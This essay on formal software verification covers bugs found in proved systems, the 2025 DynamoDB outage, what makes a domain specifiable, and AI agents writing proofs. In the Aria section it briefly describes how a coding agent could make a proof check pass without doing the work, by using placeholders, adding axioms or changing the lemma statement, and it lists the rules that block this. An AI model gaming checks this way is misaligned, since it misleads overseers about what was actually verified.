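Chapar's algorithms assume a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its developers used UDP, a basic internet protocol that may lose or repeat messages. In one of the researchers' tests, client A stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Client B reads the request and stores "Reply" under a second key. The network then delivers A's first message again, and the server overwrites "Request" with "NA". Client C can now see the reply but not the request that caused it, which Chapar's proof was supposed to rule out.

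Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash between those two steps lost the data. Testers can find such a fault by crashing the program at every step of a save. The ShardStore team at AWS did something similar with random crashes.

Another of Verdi's crashes happened inside code generated from the proved part. When a server comes back after a failure, the leading server lists the entries that the returning server missed, using a function that calls itself once for each entry. If the returning server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the leader ran out of memory for nested calls and crashed. The returning server could then crash each new leader in the same way. The function would have computed the right list, but its proof did not cover memory use.

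Fonseca and colleagues turned their tests into a toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Part of it runs the joining code without the proved code and checks whether that code meets the assumptions that the proof relies on. This is manageable because the parts where the researchers found bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long. IronFleet had no bugs in its joining code and had the fewest unproved components of the three systems. Its developers had even proved that every message fits into a single packet.

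### Faulty tools

Three bugs in IronFleet's tools could make a failed check look like a successful one. The developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started. The verifier then printed a message that it had finished with no errors, then a second message saying that the prover had died. The program that managed the process read only the first message, so it accepted and built any program, including one that asserted that false is true.

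The third bug appeared on Linux and macOS. If the user interrupted a run, the verifier reported that the files had passed.

The first problem is easy to catch by giving the tools something false and making sure they reject it. This test has to run on the machine that will produce the final result, since a prover that works on one computer may run out of memory on another. The two bugs that let bad programs through were outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. The wrong proof rules on Line 14 and the 2026 soundness bug in Lean, which made it possible to prove something false, were closer to the reasoning itself.

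#### Testing compilers with random programs

A proof about source code also depends on the compiler. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared checksums of the final data. A compiler whose result differed from the majority was probably wrong. This method works without knowing the right answer in advance, but it would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared.

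The hard part of building Csmith was making it generate programs with only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as signed integer overflow, and another 52 kinds where the compiler may choose among several options. Two correct compilers can produce different results from a program that does any of these things. Csmith therefore analyses each program while generating it, discards unsafe fragments and adds run-time checks.

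In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two leading open-source compilers. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to delay a release. All 11 compilers tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation correct. The first mistranslation that Yang and colleagues found in it involved this line:

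`return -1 <= (1 && x);`

The expression in brackets is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0 because it did not treat the comparison as signed. This bug and five others like it were in the front end, which processed the C code before the proved part of the compiler did. The main developer responded by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

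Two other bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction has only 16 bits for the size, too few for a signed number that large. The description omitted this limit because the developers relied on the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject oversized values. The assembler did so, and the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

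Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert. By early 2011 its development version was the only compiler in which they could find no mistranslations. They found bugs in the optimisation stage of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's, which had proofs. This comparison is some of the best evidence available that proof prevents bugs. However, Csmith, the tool that generated the test programs, did not produce floating-point arithmetic or recursion, among other things. Regehr, one of the researchers, later wrote that confidence in CompCert still depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and of the processor are right.

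### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, customers using the northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) could not make new connections to the DynamoDB database for almost three hours. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and some did not recover until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the automation that maintains the service's entries in DNS, the directory that translates names into machines' numerical addresses.

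A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate locations and install the plans. Having three means that the work continues if one fails. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, gives a transcript of a talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, who used made-up plan numbers to explain what happened. In simplified form:

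1. Enactor A picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use. It is.
2. A has to wait for a lock, and by bad luck it fails to get it several times in a row. Meanwhile the other Enactors install newer plans, up to 145.
3. B finishes installing plan 145 and starts to delete plans that are much older.
4. A finally gets the lock and installs plan 110, relying on the check it made in step 1.
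5. B deletes plan 110, which is now the plan in use.

DynamoDB's name then led to no addresses. Installing the next plan should have fixed this, but every installation also had to update a record of the previous plan, in case an operator wanted to go back to it. The previous plan no longer existed, so every attempt failed, and engineers had to repair the entries by hand.

Amazon's engineers had checked DynamoDB with TLA+ before the outage, but Tim Rath's model covered only how the database copies its data. Howard said the team had no formal model of the DNS automation. They built one in TLA+ after the outage, and it showed that the original design was correct. Small changes to the code over the years had introduced the race. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) concludes that a model made at design time would not have caught the bug, because the bug did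 not exist yet.

The team might have caught the race by updating a model and checking it again with each change, if the model was detailed enough. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes an outsider's reconstruction, which began with ChatGPT translating someone else's model into TLA+. The translation treated all of an Enactor's work as one uninterrupted step, so no race could occur. The author then split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, and the model violated the invariant that the active plan is never deleted. Ordinary tests had little chance of finding this sequence of steps, since by Howard's estimate a test could run a million times without producing it.

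To find out where the code had drifted, the engineers asked Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to compare it with the new model. Some of the differences it found were harmless simplifications in the model, and others had led to the race. The team had a fix ready by 22 October and had installed it in every region by 28 October. (Howard was describing his employer's product, but the team did rely on the comparison when it decided to turn the automation back on.)

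Checking the DNS automation would not have prevented everything that followed, because a model of it would not have covered the next failure. When DynamoDB came back, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew contact with a very large number of them. The renewals took so long that they expired before the work was complete, which created more renewals in a metastable failure much like a retry storm. Engineers ended it by limiting new work and restarting machines, about three hours after DynamoDB had recovered.

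### Fetzer's argument and the evidence

These cases support Fetzer on the narrow point that a proof concerns a model. Chapar's network was less reliable than the one in its proof, and CompCert's PowerPC had a limit that the formal description lacked. However, no hardware malfunctioned in any of these cases. UDP is allowed to repeat messages, and the processor's instruction had always had 16 bits for the size. People had described these details wrongly or left them out, and careful reading or testing could have revealed the mistakes. An argument based on the difference between logic and physical machines is little help in predicting such mistakes.

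The reply to Fetzer holds up well where somebody knew which parts were unproved. CompCert's mistranslations came from its unproved front end, so a tester with limited time would have done well to start there, and the same is true of seL4's unproved code. The DynamoDB outage isn't evidence for either side, because nobody had proved anything about the automation.

KRACK is harder to explain with that reply. Nobody had listed the assumption that a device installs each key only once, so nobody could test it, and the proof probably made people less inclined to look. Verdi's developers had also not listed the assumption that their proved function would have the memory it needed. Fonseca and colleagues found the resulting crash by running the whole system, including the proved parts, after applying fixes for two other bugs.

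## What made these three domains specifiable

Each of the three industrial projects left a good deal unspecified. AWS's engineers left out slow responses, Matra left out anything that could only delay a train, and seL4's developers left out how long the processor's instructions take. Because the people in each project had the same tools for the parts they specified and the parts they didn't, comparing those parts is a better guide to what makes work specifiable than looking at the successes alone.

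### What the specified parts had in common

The table lists features that might explain the successes, shows where a project lacked one, and includes a part of the same systems that the specification did not cover.

| Feature | AWS designs | Line 14 safety software | seL4 | An omitted part that lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agreed what counted as wrong | Yes: lost data | Yes: a collision | Partly: broken isolation, but the developers chose most details | AWS: how long a slow spell may last |
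| Behaviour consists of discrete states and steps | Yes | Yes, with the track divided into blocks | Yes | seL4: timing |
| The interface is narrow | Missing: a long list of possible events | Yes: mainly position reports and targets | Yes: system calls, faults and interrupts | seL4: devices that write directly to memory |
| Whatever lies beyond it may do anything | Partly: listed failures, in any order | Partly: the unproved software, but not the track | Partly: all programs, but not the hardware | Line 14: hardware faults |
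| The specification is shorter than the system | Yes | Not shown | Yes | seL4: which thread runs first |
| The specification is steadier than the system | Missing: services change constantly | Yes | Missing while the proof was under way | AWS: the DNS automation |
| Designers could change the system to suit the proof | Partly: some systems already existed | Yes | Yes | AWS: disks and networks without guaranteed response times |
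| Failure was costly enough to pay for the work | Yes | Yes | Missing: research money paid for it | Line 14: delays |
| Doing nothing is safe | Yes: do not confirm the write | Yes: stop the train | Yes: refuse the request | AWS: retry storms |

Agreement about what counts as wrong is useful only if it is quite precise. Everyone at AWS would have called a retry storm a failure, but nobody had defined when a slowdown became unacceptable. Hardly anyone outside the seL4 project probably had an opinion about which error code a malformed request should produce. The developers chose one and wrote it into the specification. So a task can be specifiable without prior agreement if somebody has the authority to settle the details.

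A lost record is wrong however rarely it happens, so the engineers only had to ask whether the system could ever lose one. For slow responses, they would have had to ask how often and for how long. This difference mattered more than whether the behavior consisted of discrete steps. A retry storm also consists of discrete steps, in which a request arrives, times out and joins the queue again.

A specification that lets the outside world do anything avoids assumptions that might be false. seL4's developers took this approach with hardware as well as programs, as far as they could. Klein and colleagues describe functions in the model that represent machine operations, such as one that reads the register recording the cause of a memory fault. The model lets that function return any value, and the developers assumed only that calling it leaves memory unchanged, which is easy to check.

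This approach has a limit, because an environment that can do anything can also stop the system from making progress. If a network may lose every message, no design can guarantee that a request gets an answer. Newcombe and colleagues therefore had to state their assumptions, such as that a communication channel carries messages as long as it has not failed.

The severity of a possible failure seems to affect who pays for a specification more than whether anyone can write one. Klein acknowledges in *Operating System Verification* that the Australian government funded NICTA, which developed seL4. That funding did not require an earlier data loss or train crash. At AWS, writing a specification often took one engineer a couple of weeks.

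### From the machine to the world

A specification can have most of these features and still not give people what they want. The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out what else it needs. Zave recalls in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood more basic matters, such as what a requirement is. They concluded that requirements concern only the environment, the part of the world the computer is supposed to affect. They published the full account in 1997 and, with Carl and Elsa Gunter, condensed it into a short reference model in 2000.

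The model has the argument used for the train doors at its centre: domain knowledge W, together with the specification S, must entail the requirement R. It adds a second argument, in which the program P, running on a computer M, must satisfy the specification:

W, S ⊢ R

M, P ⊢ S

seL4's functional-correctness proof is an argument of the second kind, and so is most of the proof work on Line 14. The first kind is about whether trains collide. Zave considers it an advantage of the framework that engineers can tell exactly when their work on requirements is complete. A proof checker could confirm the entailment, at least if somebody has written W, S and R in formal terms. It could not confirm that W is true.

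Even a true W depends on what its terms refer to. *Terminology*, the University of Waterloo's list of definitions from the 1997 account, calls the informal explanation of a basic formal term its designation. In the simplified model of Line 14, the designation of the set *occupied* might be "the blocks that contain the front of a train". If a long train then has its front in block 8 and its last carriage in block 7, block 7 is not in *occupied*. A train behind it, in block 5, can receive block 7 as its target and run into the last carriage, even though every lemma is proved. Changing the designation to "the blocks that contain any part of a train" removes the fault in the model without changing the mathematics, but the sensors must then supply different information.

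#### Doors and passengers

How much an engineer can put into W depends on what kind of thing it describes. Jackson, in *Problem Analysis and Structure*, distinguishes three kinds of domain, his word for a part of the world that matters to the problem:

- A causal domain obeys physical laws, so one event brings about another. Switching on a lift's motor winds the cable, which raises the car, which triggers the sensor at the next floor.
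- A lexical domain consists of data. Its properties are matters of definition. A bicycle with one wheel is broken, but a pair of integers with only one integer is simply not a pair.
- A biddable domain consists of people. Designers can give them instructions but cannot make them comply.

Train doors are causal, in that power to the motor moves them and a sensor registers when they have closed. Motors and sensors sometimes fail, and Jackson suggests treating such failures as a separate problem where they matter. ClearSy did roughly this for the platform doors on Line 13.

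Some requirements about passengers can still be specified, even though passengers are biddable. One is that nobody falls out of a moving train. The machine keeps the doors closed unless the train is at rest, and the domain knowledge is that people cannot pass through closed doors. This relies only on what passengers are physically unable to do. Jackson gives the example of a steel press operator, who cannot have one hand under the hammer while pressing a start button six feet away.

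Suppose the requirement is that everyone who wants to get off the train does so before the doors close. W would have to include an assumption such as "passengers standing by the doors move aside", which no physical law guarantees. An engineer could instead require the doors to stay open for twenty seconds. The machine can do this reliably, but on a crowded train some people will still miss their stop.

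Jackson notes that designers can nearly always rely on a train driver to follow instructions, since a driver who does not may face an investigation or even prosecution. He recommends assuming correct behaviour in one part of the problem and dealing with mistakes in another. A cash machine user, by contrast, has read no manual, so the design must cope with everything the user could physically do. On Line 14, the section computers had to prevent collisions even if a driver overrode a stop signal, so for that purpose the engineers treated a trained driver much like a cash machine user.

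Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* that the argument for a complete system built on seL4 also treats its untrusted components as malicious. A company that sold such systems co-wrote the paper.

Jackson's lexical domains help to explain why storage and operating systems were good places to start. The requirement "All committed data is present and correct" is about data the system itself holds. An engineer still has to describe how disks fail, but the computer doesn't have to infer something like the position of a train. A kernel's requirements are even closer to its specification, because most of what people want from a kernel concerns its own memory and the requests that programs make.

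### Why Line 14 is the harder case

Jackson himself later made the same distinction in *What can we expect from program verification?* (2006). He puts operating systems, compilers and file systems in a carefully formalised world of program execution, and lifts, traffic lights and telephone services in a different world, where he thinks any formal statement of the requirements will always be incomplete.

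His traffic light example shows how quickly the difficulty grows. At a simple crossroads, the specification fits in a sentence or two: the two directions take turns being green for fixed periods, with both red in between. At a large junction with pedestrian buttons and road sensors, a reader can't tell whether the prescribed sequence of lights is good without knowing how wide the roads are, how long people take to cross, and how heavy the traffic is.

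Physical descriptions can also go wrong in ways that mathematical ones do not. Formal terms become imprecise when they refer to real things, measurements are approximate, and there is no limit to the facts that might matter. Effects that are harmless separately can also cause a failure together. Jackson describes a machine tool with two motors that can each start safely alone but overload the power supply if they start together under full load. He concludes that "logic can show only the presence of errors, never their absence" in descriptions of the physical world.

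Line 14 belongs with the lifts under this classification, and RATP's 400 safety criticisms of its specifications fit Jackson's view. Yet the software apparently needed no modification in its first 18 years, probably in large part because railways are so regular. A train can only go where the track goes, and railways had been keeping trains apart by dividing track into blocks since the nineteenth century. Matra's engineers were therefore formalising rules that people had tested for generations. Jackson similarly argues that established branches of engineering arrive at their requirements by trying one version after another, which has taken more than 120 years for motor vehicles.

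The other advantage was that a train, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop. If the software could not establish that the track ahead was clear, it could hold the train without violating the safety requirement. The AWS designs and seL4 had equivalents, since a database can leave a write unconfirmed and a kernel can return an error code. When a safe response is always available, the designer doesn't have to describe the world completely, because any missing or doubtful case can default to that response.

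This may be the most useful feature in the table, and it also shows where the difficulties will be. A retry storm is a failure to answer requests, so refusing more of them is at best a partial remedy. When trains stop in tunnels and passengers have to walk out, stopping, which is the safe response, has become the problem. Jackson separates service from safety in his lift. One component provides service, and a second watches for faults and can overrule the first. The division of Line 14's software had much the same effect.

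However, it is not always hard to guarantee that something will happen. Klein and colleagues proved that every system call eventually returns control to a program, so the kernel can never get stuck in an endless loop. They could prove this because it depended on the kernel's own code and a few assumptions about the processor. A promise that every customer gets an answer within a second is harder to guarantee because it also depends on other people's disks and the number of customers.

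### Projects that did not finish

This evidence comes from three projects chosen because they succeeded. The features in the table might also be common in failed projects, or they might be shared by any well-run software project.

In an early attempt to build an operating system proved correct, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out in the 1970s to prove the functional correctness of the UCLA Secure Unix kernel by refinement, as seL4's developers later did. According to Klein and colleagues, they finished 90 per cent of the specification and 20 per cent of the proofs in five person-years. They also had to simplify the kernel to make proof feasible, which made it about ten times slower.

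The Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS, was specified more fully, but less of it was proved. SRI, a research institute in California, began the design in 1973 and published the final report in 1980. *The foundations of a provably secure operating system (PSOS)* (Feiertag and Neumann, 1979) describes a method based on formally stated requirements and a formal specification of each module. The design had seventeen layers. The lowest handled capabilities, the unforgeable references that seL4 also uses, and the highest interpreted users' requests. Each layer could depend only on itself and those below it.

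The Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) was named for the proofs its design was meant to allow. Two of its designers, Neumann and Feiertag, report in *PSOS Revisited* that the team carried out some simple illustrative proofs, but that calling PSOS a proven secure system would be incorrect.

These projects had many of the features in the table. People agreed that one user should not be able to read another's files, and the designers were free to choose the interface and rearrange the system. In both cases they wrote most or all of the specification, but they lacked a practical way to prove that code met it. Klein and colleagues largely blame the tools of the time, which handled even pointers poorly, though pointers are a basic feature of most kernel code. Later projects had similar trouble. VFiasco and its successor Robin aimed to verify kernels written in C++ and produced a precise model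 of much of the language, but did not verify any substantial part of a kernel.

These features help explain why people could specify these systems, but not why the proofs succeeded. Anyone planning such work should estimate the specification and the proof separately. UCLA's team, for example, could have reported that its specification was nearly done when most of the proof was still to do.

A specification language can also hide a problem, as it did in PSOS. An old security flaw occurs when a module leaves data in memory where the next user can find it. Designers could not refer to such leftover data in the PSOS specification language, so proving that the *design* had none was almost trivial. Proving the same of a real program would still have required showing that the code matched the specification, which nobody did for PSOS.

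None of this fully answers the objection. UCLA Secure Unix and PSOS were operating systems, so they are weak evidence about domains where no one could write a specification. A team that spent a year trying to specify a benefits system or a hospital's admissions procedure and gave up would be more informative, but such teams have little reason to publish.

Surveys have the same weakness. *Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (Woodcock, Larsen, Bicarregui and Fitzgerald, 2009) covered 62 industrial projects, and respondents reported better quality in 92 per cent of them. But the projects were not a random sample, and the respondents had used formal methods and often had a stake in them. The survey is good evidence that formal methods have worked in many places, but it can't show how often people tried to write a specification and failed.

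### Are real specifications as unwieldy as programs?

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, use it and find other ways to reach the same result. Nobody, the three wrote, would do this for the long and tedious proof of a program. They expected that an automatic verifier, if one were built, would always output "NOT VERIFIED", since any large program is imperfect.

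seL4 is a fairly direct counterexample to that prediction. Its proof did fail again and again, and then it went through. A machine checks the many lines that no one wants to read.

De Millo and colleagues' argument about specifications has held up better. A textbook algorithm has a short specification that can stay the same for centuries. They held that real systems are different in kind, because their specifications are often about as large as the systems and change daily or even hourly. They mentioned the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They also cited an estimate that over half the code in a production system deals with user interfaces and error messages, which they considered unverifiable by definition.

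On size, the answer depends on what one counts:

| Comparison | Specification | Program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, abstract specification, both in Isabelle | 4,900 lines | 15,000 lines | 33% |
| seL4, abstract specification against the C as written | 4,900 lines | 8,700 lines | 56% |
| seL4, executable specification, both in Isabelle | 13,000 lines | 15,000 lines | 87% |
| Line 14, all B models against the Ada | 115,000 lines | 86,000 lines | 134% |
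| ShardStore, reference models against the program | 450 lines | 44,048 lines | 1% |

Klein and colleagues give the first figure, a third, and add that the abstract specification also uses simpler concepts that are quicker to reason about. That is a saving, but a third is still the same order of magnitude. A reader who cares about thread priorities needs the executable specification, which is nearly as long as the program. The Line 14 figure includes every stage of refinement, so the abstract models must have been shorter, but the published totals do not list them separately.

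ShardStore did much better because its models describe only which data a customer should get back and leave out nearly everything that makes the program complicated. A specification can leave out the most when a large, intricate program exists to do something simple reliably or fast. A payroll with 3,000 pay rates is complicated because its rules are complicated, and a specification would have to contain every rule.

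De Millo and colleagues were partly right about change, too, as the many changes to seL4's specifications during the proofs show. They would have objected to the kind of changes as well as the number, because they thought checking a program against a specification was worthwhile only if people derived the two independently. The two are no longer independent if a program fails and somebody adjusts the specification with the program in mind, as the seL4 team did when it changed the specifications to reflect limits that the C code imposed.

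One remedy is to prove that the specification has further properties that people can judge without looking at the program, as the seL4 team did with integrity and confidentiality. A specification with many convenient adjustments might well fail this test. Potts and colleagues put the cost of seL4's security proofs at $78 per line of code, about a fifth of the cost of the correctness proof.

The three projects largely avoided user interfaces and error messages. seL4 does report errors, but it does so by returning codes to other programs, and the specification covers those codes exactly. Wording that a tired passenger has to understand is harder to specify. De Millo and colleagues were wrong that nobody could verify a useful system, but none of the three projects specified all the software that a business or a railway runs on.

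### Found or made?

The record suggests that engineers did much of the work of making these three domains specifiable.

The clearest example is seL4, whose developers accepted restrictions ranging from disabled interrupts to a reduced version of C. Klein and colleagues found that this pressure towards simplicity often improved the design. Matra's division of the Line 14 software served the same purpose as these restrictions. UCLA's researchers had made the same kind of trade but sacrificed much more speed.

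Engineers have also used formal methods on systems they did not redesign. Tim Rath found the 35-step bug in a database that he had not designed for TLA+, and RATP's PERF procedure proves safety properties of code that suppliers wrote by other methods. But these engineers checked a model of the design or a chosen set of properties, and none of them tried to prove that a whole program does exactly what its specification allows. Redesign seems to matter most for that stronger result.

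Some features of a domain that look natural are the result of earlier redesign. Computers have discrete states because engineers built them that way. Jackson points out that the voltages inside a machine vary continuously, and that the circuits are designed to read a voltage only when it clearly stands for 0 or 1. Railway blocks are a similar invention. People had spent more than a century making railways easier to specify before anyone wrote a formal specification for Line 14.

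Redesign can also move a difficulty somewhere else. seL4 leaves memory allocation to ordinary programs, but Klein and colleagues note that a system still has to trust the program that does it. Moving allocation out of the kernel let someone verify it separately, building on the kernel's proved properties, but someone still had to do that verification. Anyone who narrows a task to make it checkable, including a task for an AI system, needs to know who is now responsible for the part left out.

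## Letting AI write the proofs

UCLA researchers never finished the proofs for their secure operating system, and seL4's developers needed about 20 person-years for theirs. AI systems can now do much of this work. Language models often make plausible mistakes, which are a serious problem in most jobs but matter much less in proofs, because a proof checker rejects them as reliably as obvious ones.

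### Propose, check, revise

An AI agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs. Someone gives the agent a theorem to prove. The agent writes a proof, and the proof assistant checks each step. If a step fails, the agent gets back that step, the error message and the goal, which is what remained to be proved at that point. The agent then revises the proof and tries again.

Suppose the theorem is that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The agent might write:

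1. Assume P and Q. Call the first assumption HP and the second HQ.
2. To prove "Q and P", prove Q and then prove P.
3. Q follows from HP.

Step 3 fails because the goal is Q, and HP is the assumption that P is true. If the error message identifies the failed step, the goal Q and the available assumptions HP and HQ, it is nearly obvious that the fix is to use HQ. If the message reports only that the proof failed, the agent has to guess what went wrong.

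*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a system built around this loop, and its trial on Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Iris consists largely of lemmas, smaller theorems that later proofs build on, and an expert can spend hours or days proving one.

Earlier AI provers for Rocq followed a strategy fixed by their designers, such as predicting one proof step at a time. They typically proved 12 to 48 per cent of the theorems in their tests. Aria gives an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, the name of a lemma and lets it decide how to proceed. The agent gets up to thirty tries per lemma and remembers its earlier attempts.

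An agent that can edit the file freely can also make it pass without doing the work, so Aria enforces some rules:

- The agent may not use placeholders for missing proofs (Rocq's equivalent of "sorry") or add an axiom that assumes the result.
- The lemma must still be in the file afterwards, with its statement unchanged.
- The agent may not import extra libraries.
- A proof step that runs for more than five minutes counts as a failure, because some automatic steps never stop.

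Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, 79 per cent of them on the first try. One lemma needed 28 retries, the most of any and close to the limit. The run used about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per lemma, and nobody intervened after it started.

### Could Aria have remembered the proofs?

The Iris proofs have been public for years, so the model may well have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues removed each original proof and ran the agent without access to the internet or the project's version history, so it could not look the proof up. They also report that, apart from trivial one-line cases, Aria's proofs differ from the originals.

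Neither point rules out memorization. A sandbox can't remove what a model learned in training, and it could reuse the idea of a memorized proof but write it differently. Kan and colleagues therefore also tested Aria on 72 lemmas from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean, for which no Lean proofs existed. Aria proved all of them in under two hours. This is better evidence against memorization, but proofs of the corresponding Rocq lemmas were already public, so the agent may have been translating those.

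How people prepared the work probably matters more than memory. Every lemma in the main test already had a finished proof, so it was provable. People had also chosen the definitions and divided the subject into 4,257 pieces. Smaller pieces seem to help. Aria proved 90 per cent of the 72 Lean lemmas at the first try, compared with 76 per cent of the 49 larger Rocq lemmas covering the same material.

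Aria shows that an agent can fill in the proofs of a well-organised library, but someone starting a new project also has to organise the library.

### Scores on seL4's theorems

Researchers have used seL4's theorems as a test for AI provers too, again with the original proofs removed. The published scores rise quickly, but they come from different sets of theorems:

| System | Model | Theorems tested | Proved |
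|---|---|---|---|
| Selene | GPT-4 | 340, selected | 27.06% |
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | A small model trained on other seL4 proofs | 660, from ten kinds of seL4 proof | 51.67% |
| He and colleagues, July 2026 | A small model trained on other seL4 proofs, plus a search | About 2,800, from a benchmark called FVEL | 77.6% |

*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the Selene score as the previous best. But Selene's theorems were relatively easy, with proofs of one to five lines. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Selene's method, run with the newer GPT-4o, proved only 5.6 per cent of the theorems in the paper's own test set. The improvement on comparable theorems may therefore be larger than the table shows.

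However, Sledgehammer, an automatic tool that comes with Isabelle, proved 40.3 per cent of the theorems in He and colleagues' test set without a language model. Their own system uses its model to generate 128 possible next steps at each point, tries them in Isabelle, discards any that lead to a false statement, and continues from the most promising. If the search fails, the system runs Sledgehammer as a last attempt.

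Counting theorems also overstates the result, because short proofs are common and much easier. The system proved only about 20 per cent of the theorems whose original proofs were longer than ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36.2 per cent of the lines of proof, which is a better measure of how much work it could save.

These scores probably understate what current systems can do. Both 2026 studies used models small enough to run on a company's own computers. He and colleagues did try two larger models from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on a single seL4 theorem, but both failed, partly because they cited lemmas that don't exist. Nobody in these studies tested a leading model on the whole test set in a loop like Aria's.

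### Finding the invariant

In the seL4 tests, people had already found the invariants, a task that had taken most of the effort in the kernel's first proof. *TLAPS-Bench*, published in November 2026, leaves that task to the agent. The agent receives a TLA+ design of a real system and a property to prove. It can't change either, but it can add its own invariants and lemmas.

One task concerns etcd, a data store whose servers elect a leader. Elections happen in numbered terms, and the property to prove is that no two servers lead in the same term. This is true, but a proof can't simply show that each step preserves it. If server A leads term 5 while server B, a candidate in the same term, also holds votes from a majority, the property holds because there is only one leader. One step later B becomes leader too, and the property fails.

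The system can never reach such a state, but the proof has to show why. The agent found a stronger invariant: every leader has votes from a majority, and no server votes for two candidates in one term. Any two majorities share at least one server, so if a term had two leaders, that server would have voted for both, which the invariant forbids.

Agents can use a model checker to test a guessed invariant before trying to prove it. Even so, the best model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of 70 properties (44.3 per cent). Later scores may not be comparable, because the benchmark's creators remove tasks once agents can solve them reliably.

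The same researchers, including Chris Newcombe, who wrote about TLA+ at Amazon, also used agents to write the first proofs of other designs. These included several write-ahead logs, in which a database records each change before making it. Engineers had already model-checked those designs heavily, and the proofs extend the result beyond finite models.

### A second kernel, in 102 days

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, the MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to prove properties of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system that was not designed for proof. No earlier proof of this kernel existed for the agents to reproduce from their training data, although the researchers' method builds on Iris.

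The main theorem describes what can appear on the computer's console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem also covers several other commands, combinations of commands, and files that must survive a power failure. To prove it, the agents had to account for everything underneath, including the file system, the disk controller and the boot code.

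| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the kernel | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Size of the proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 1.6 million lines of Rocq |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days, with AI agents |
| Main property | The C does only what a specification of the whole kernel allows | Only permitted output appears for the covered commands, and the kernel's invariants hold |
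| Compiler | Assumed correct | No assumption needed, because the proof is about the compiled program |
| Assembly and startup code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| System calls always finish | Proved | Left out |

xv6 has most of the features that seL4's developers avoided. Several cores run kernel code at once, and interrupts can arrive while they do. The proof covers every interleaving, down to the separate memory reads within one instruction, although it assumes a particular model of how the cores share memory.

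If both researchers worked full time for 102 days, the project took about seven person-months. That is roughly 1/35 of the effort for seL4, or 1/19 counting only the 11 person-years of proof specific to that kernel. Neither ratio includes the cost of running the AI. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also started with Iris, which others had spent a decade developing, and an existing formal description of the RISC-V processor. They built the rest of their framework within the 102 days.

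Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof in detail and were heavily involved in writing the specifications for its intermediate layers. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They did not have to read the proofs, which contain about 240 lines for every line of xv6.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also exposed a bug in the official RISC-V description, which the proofs had assumed to be correct.

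The xv6 theorem is weaker than seL4's in some ways. It is purely a safety property, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator, type the command and see the answer. That shows the theorem isn't empty, but it doesn't prove that every program keeps making progress. The proof also doesn't show that one program's data stays hidden from another, a property seL4's developers later proved for their kernel.

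### Proofs about software already in use

The statement that people have to judge can be much shorter than the program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and check for crashes.

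A fuzz test already contains most of a specification, because it includes the code to run and defines what must not happen. The researchers turned the tests into formal statements automatically, and Claude wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property is that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

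The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was a vulnerability in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

A library that returned the wrong answer every time could still pass if it never crashed or failed an assertion. The proofs cover 239 places where the tests call the libraries, and a program that uses a library differently may run code that no test runs. The proofs are also about programs compiled for RISC-V, but most people run these libraries on Intel or ARM processors, where the compiled code is different.

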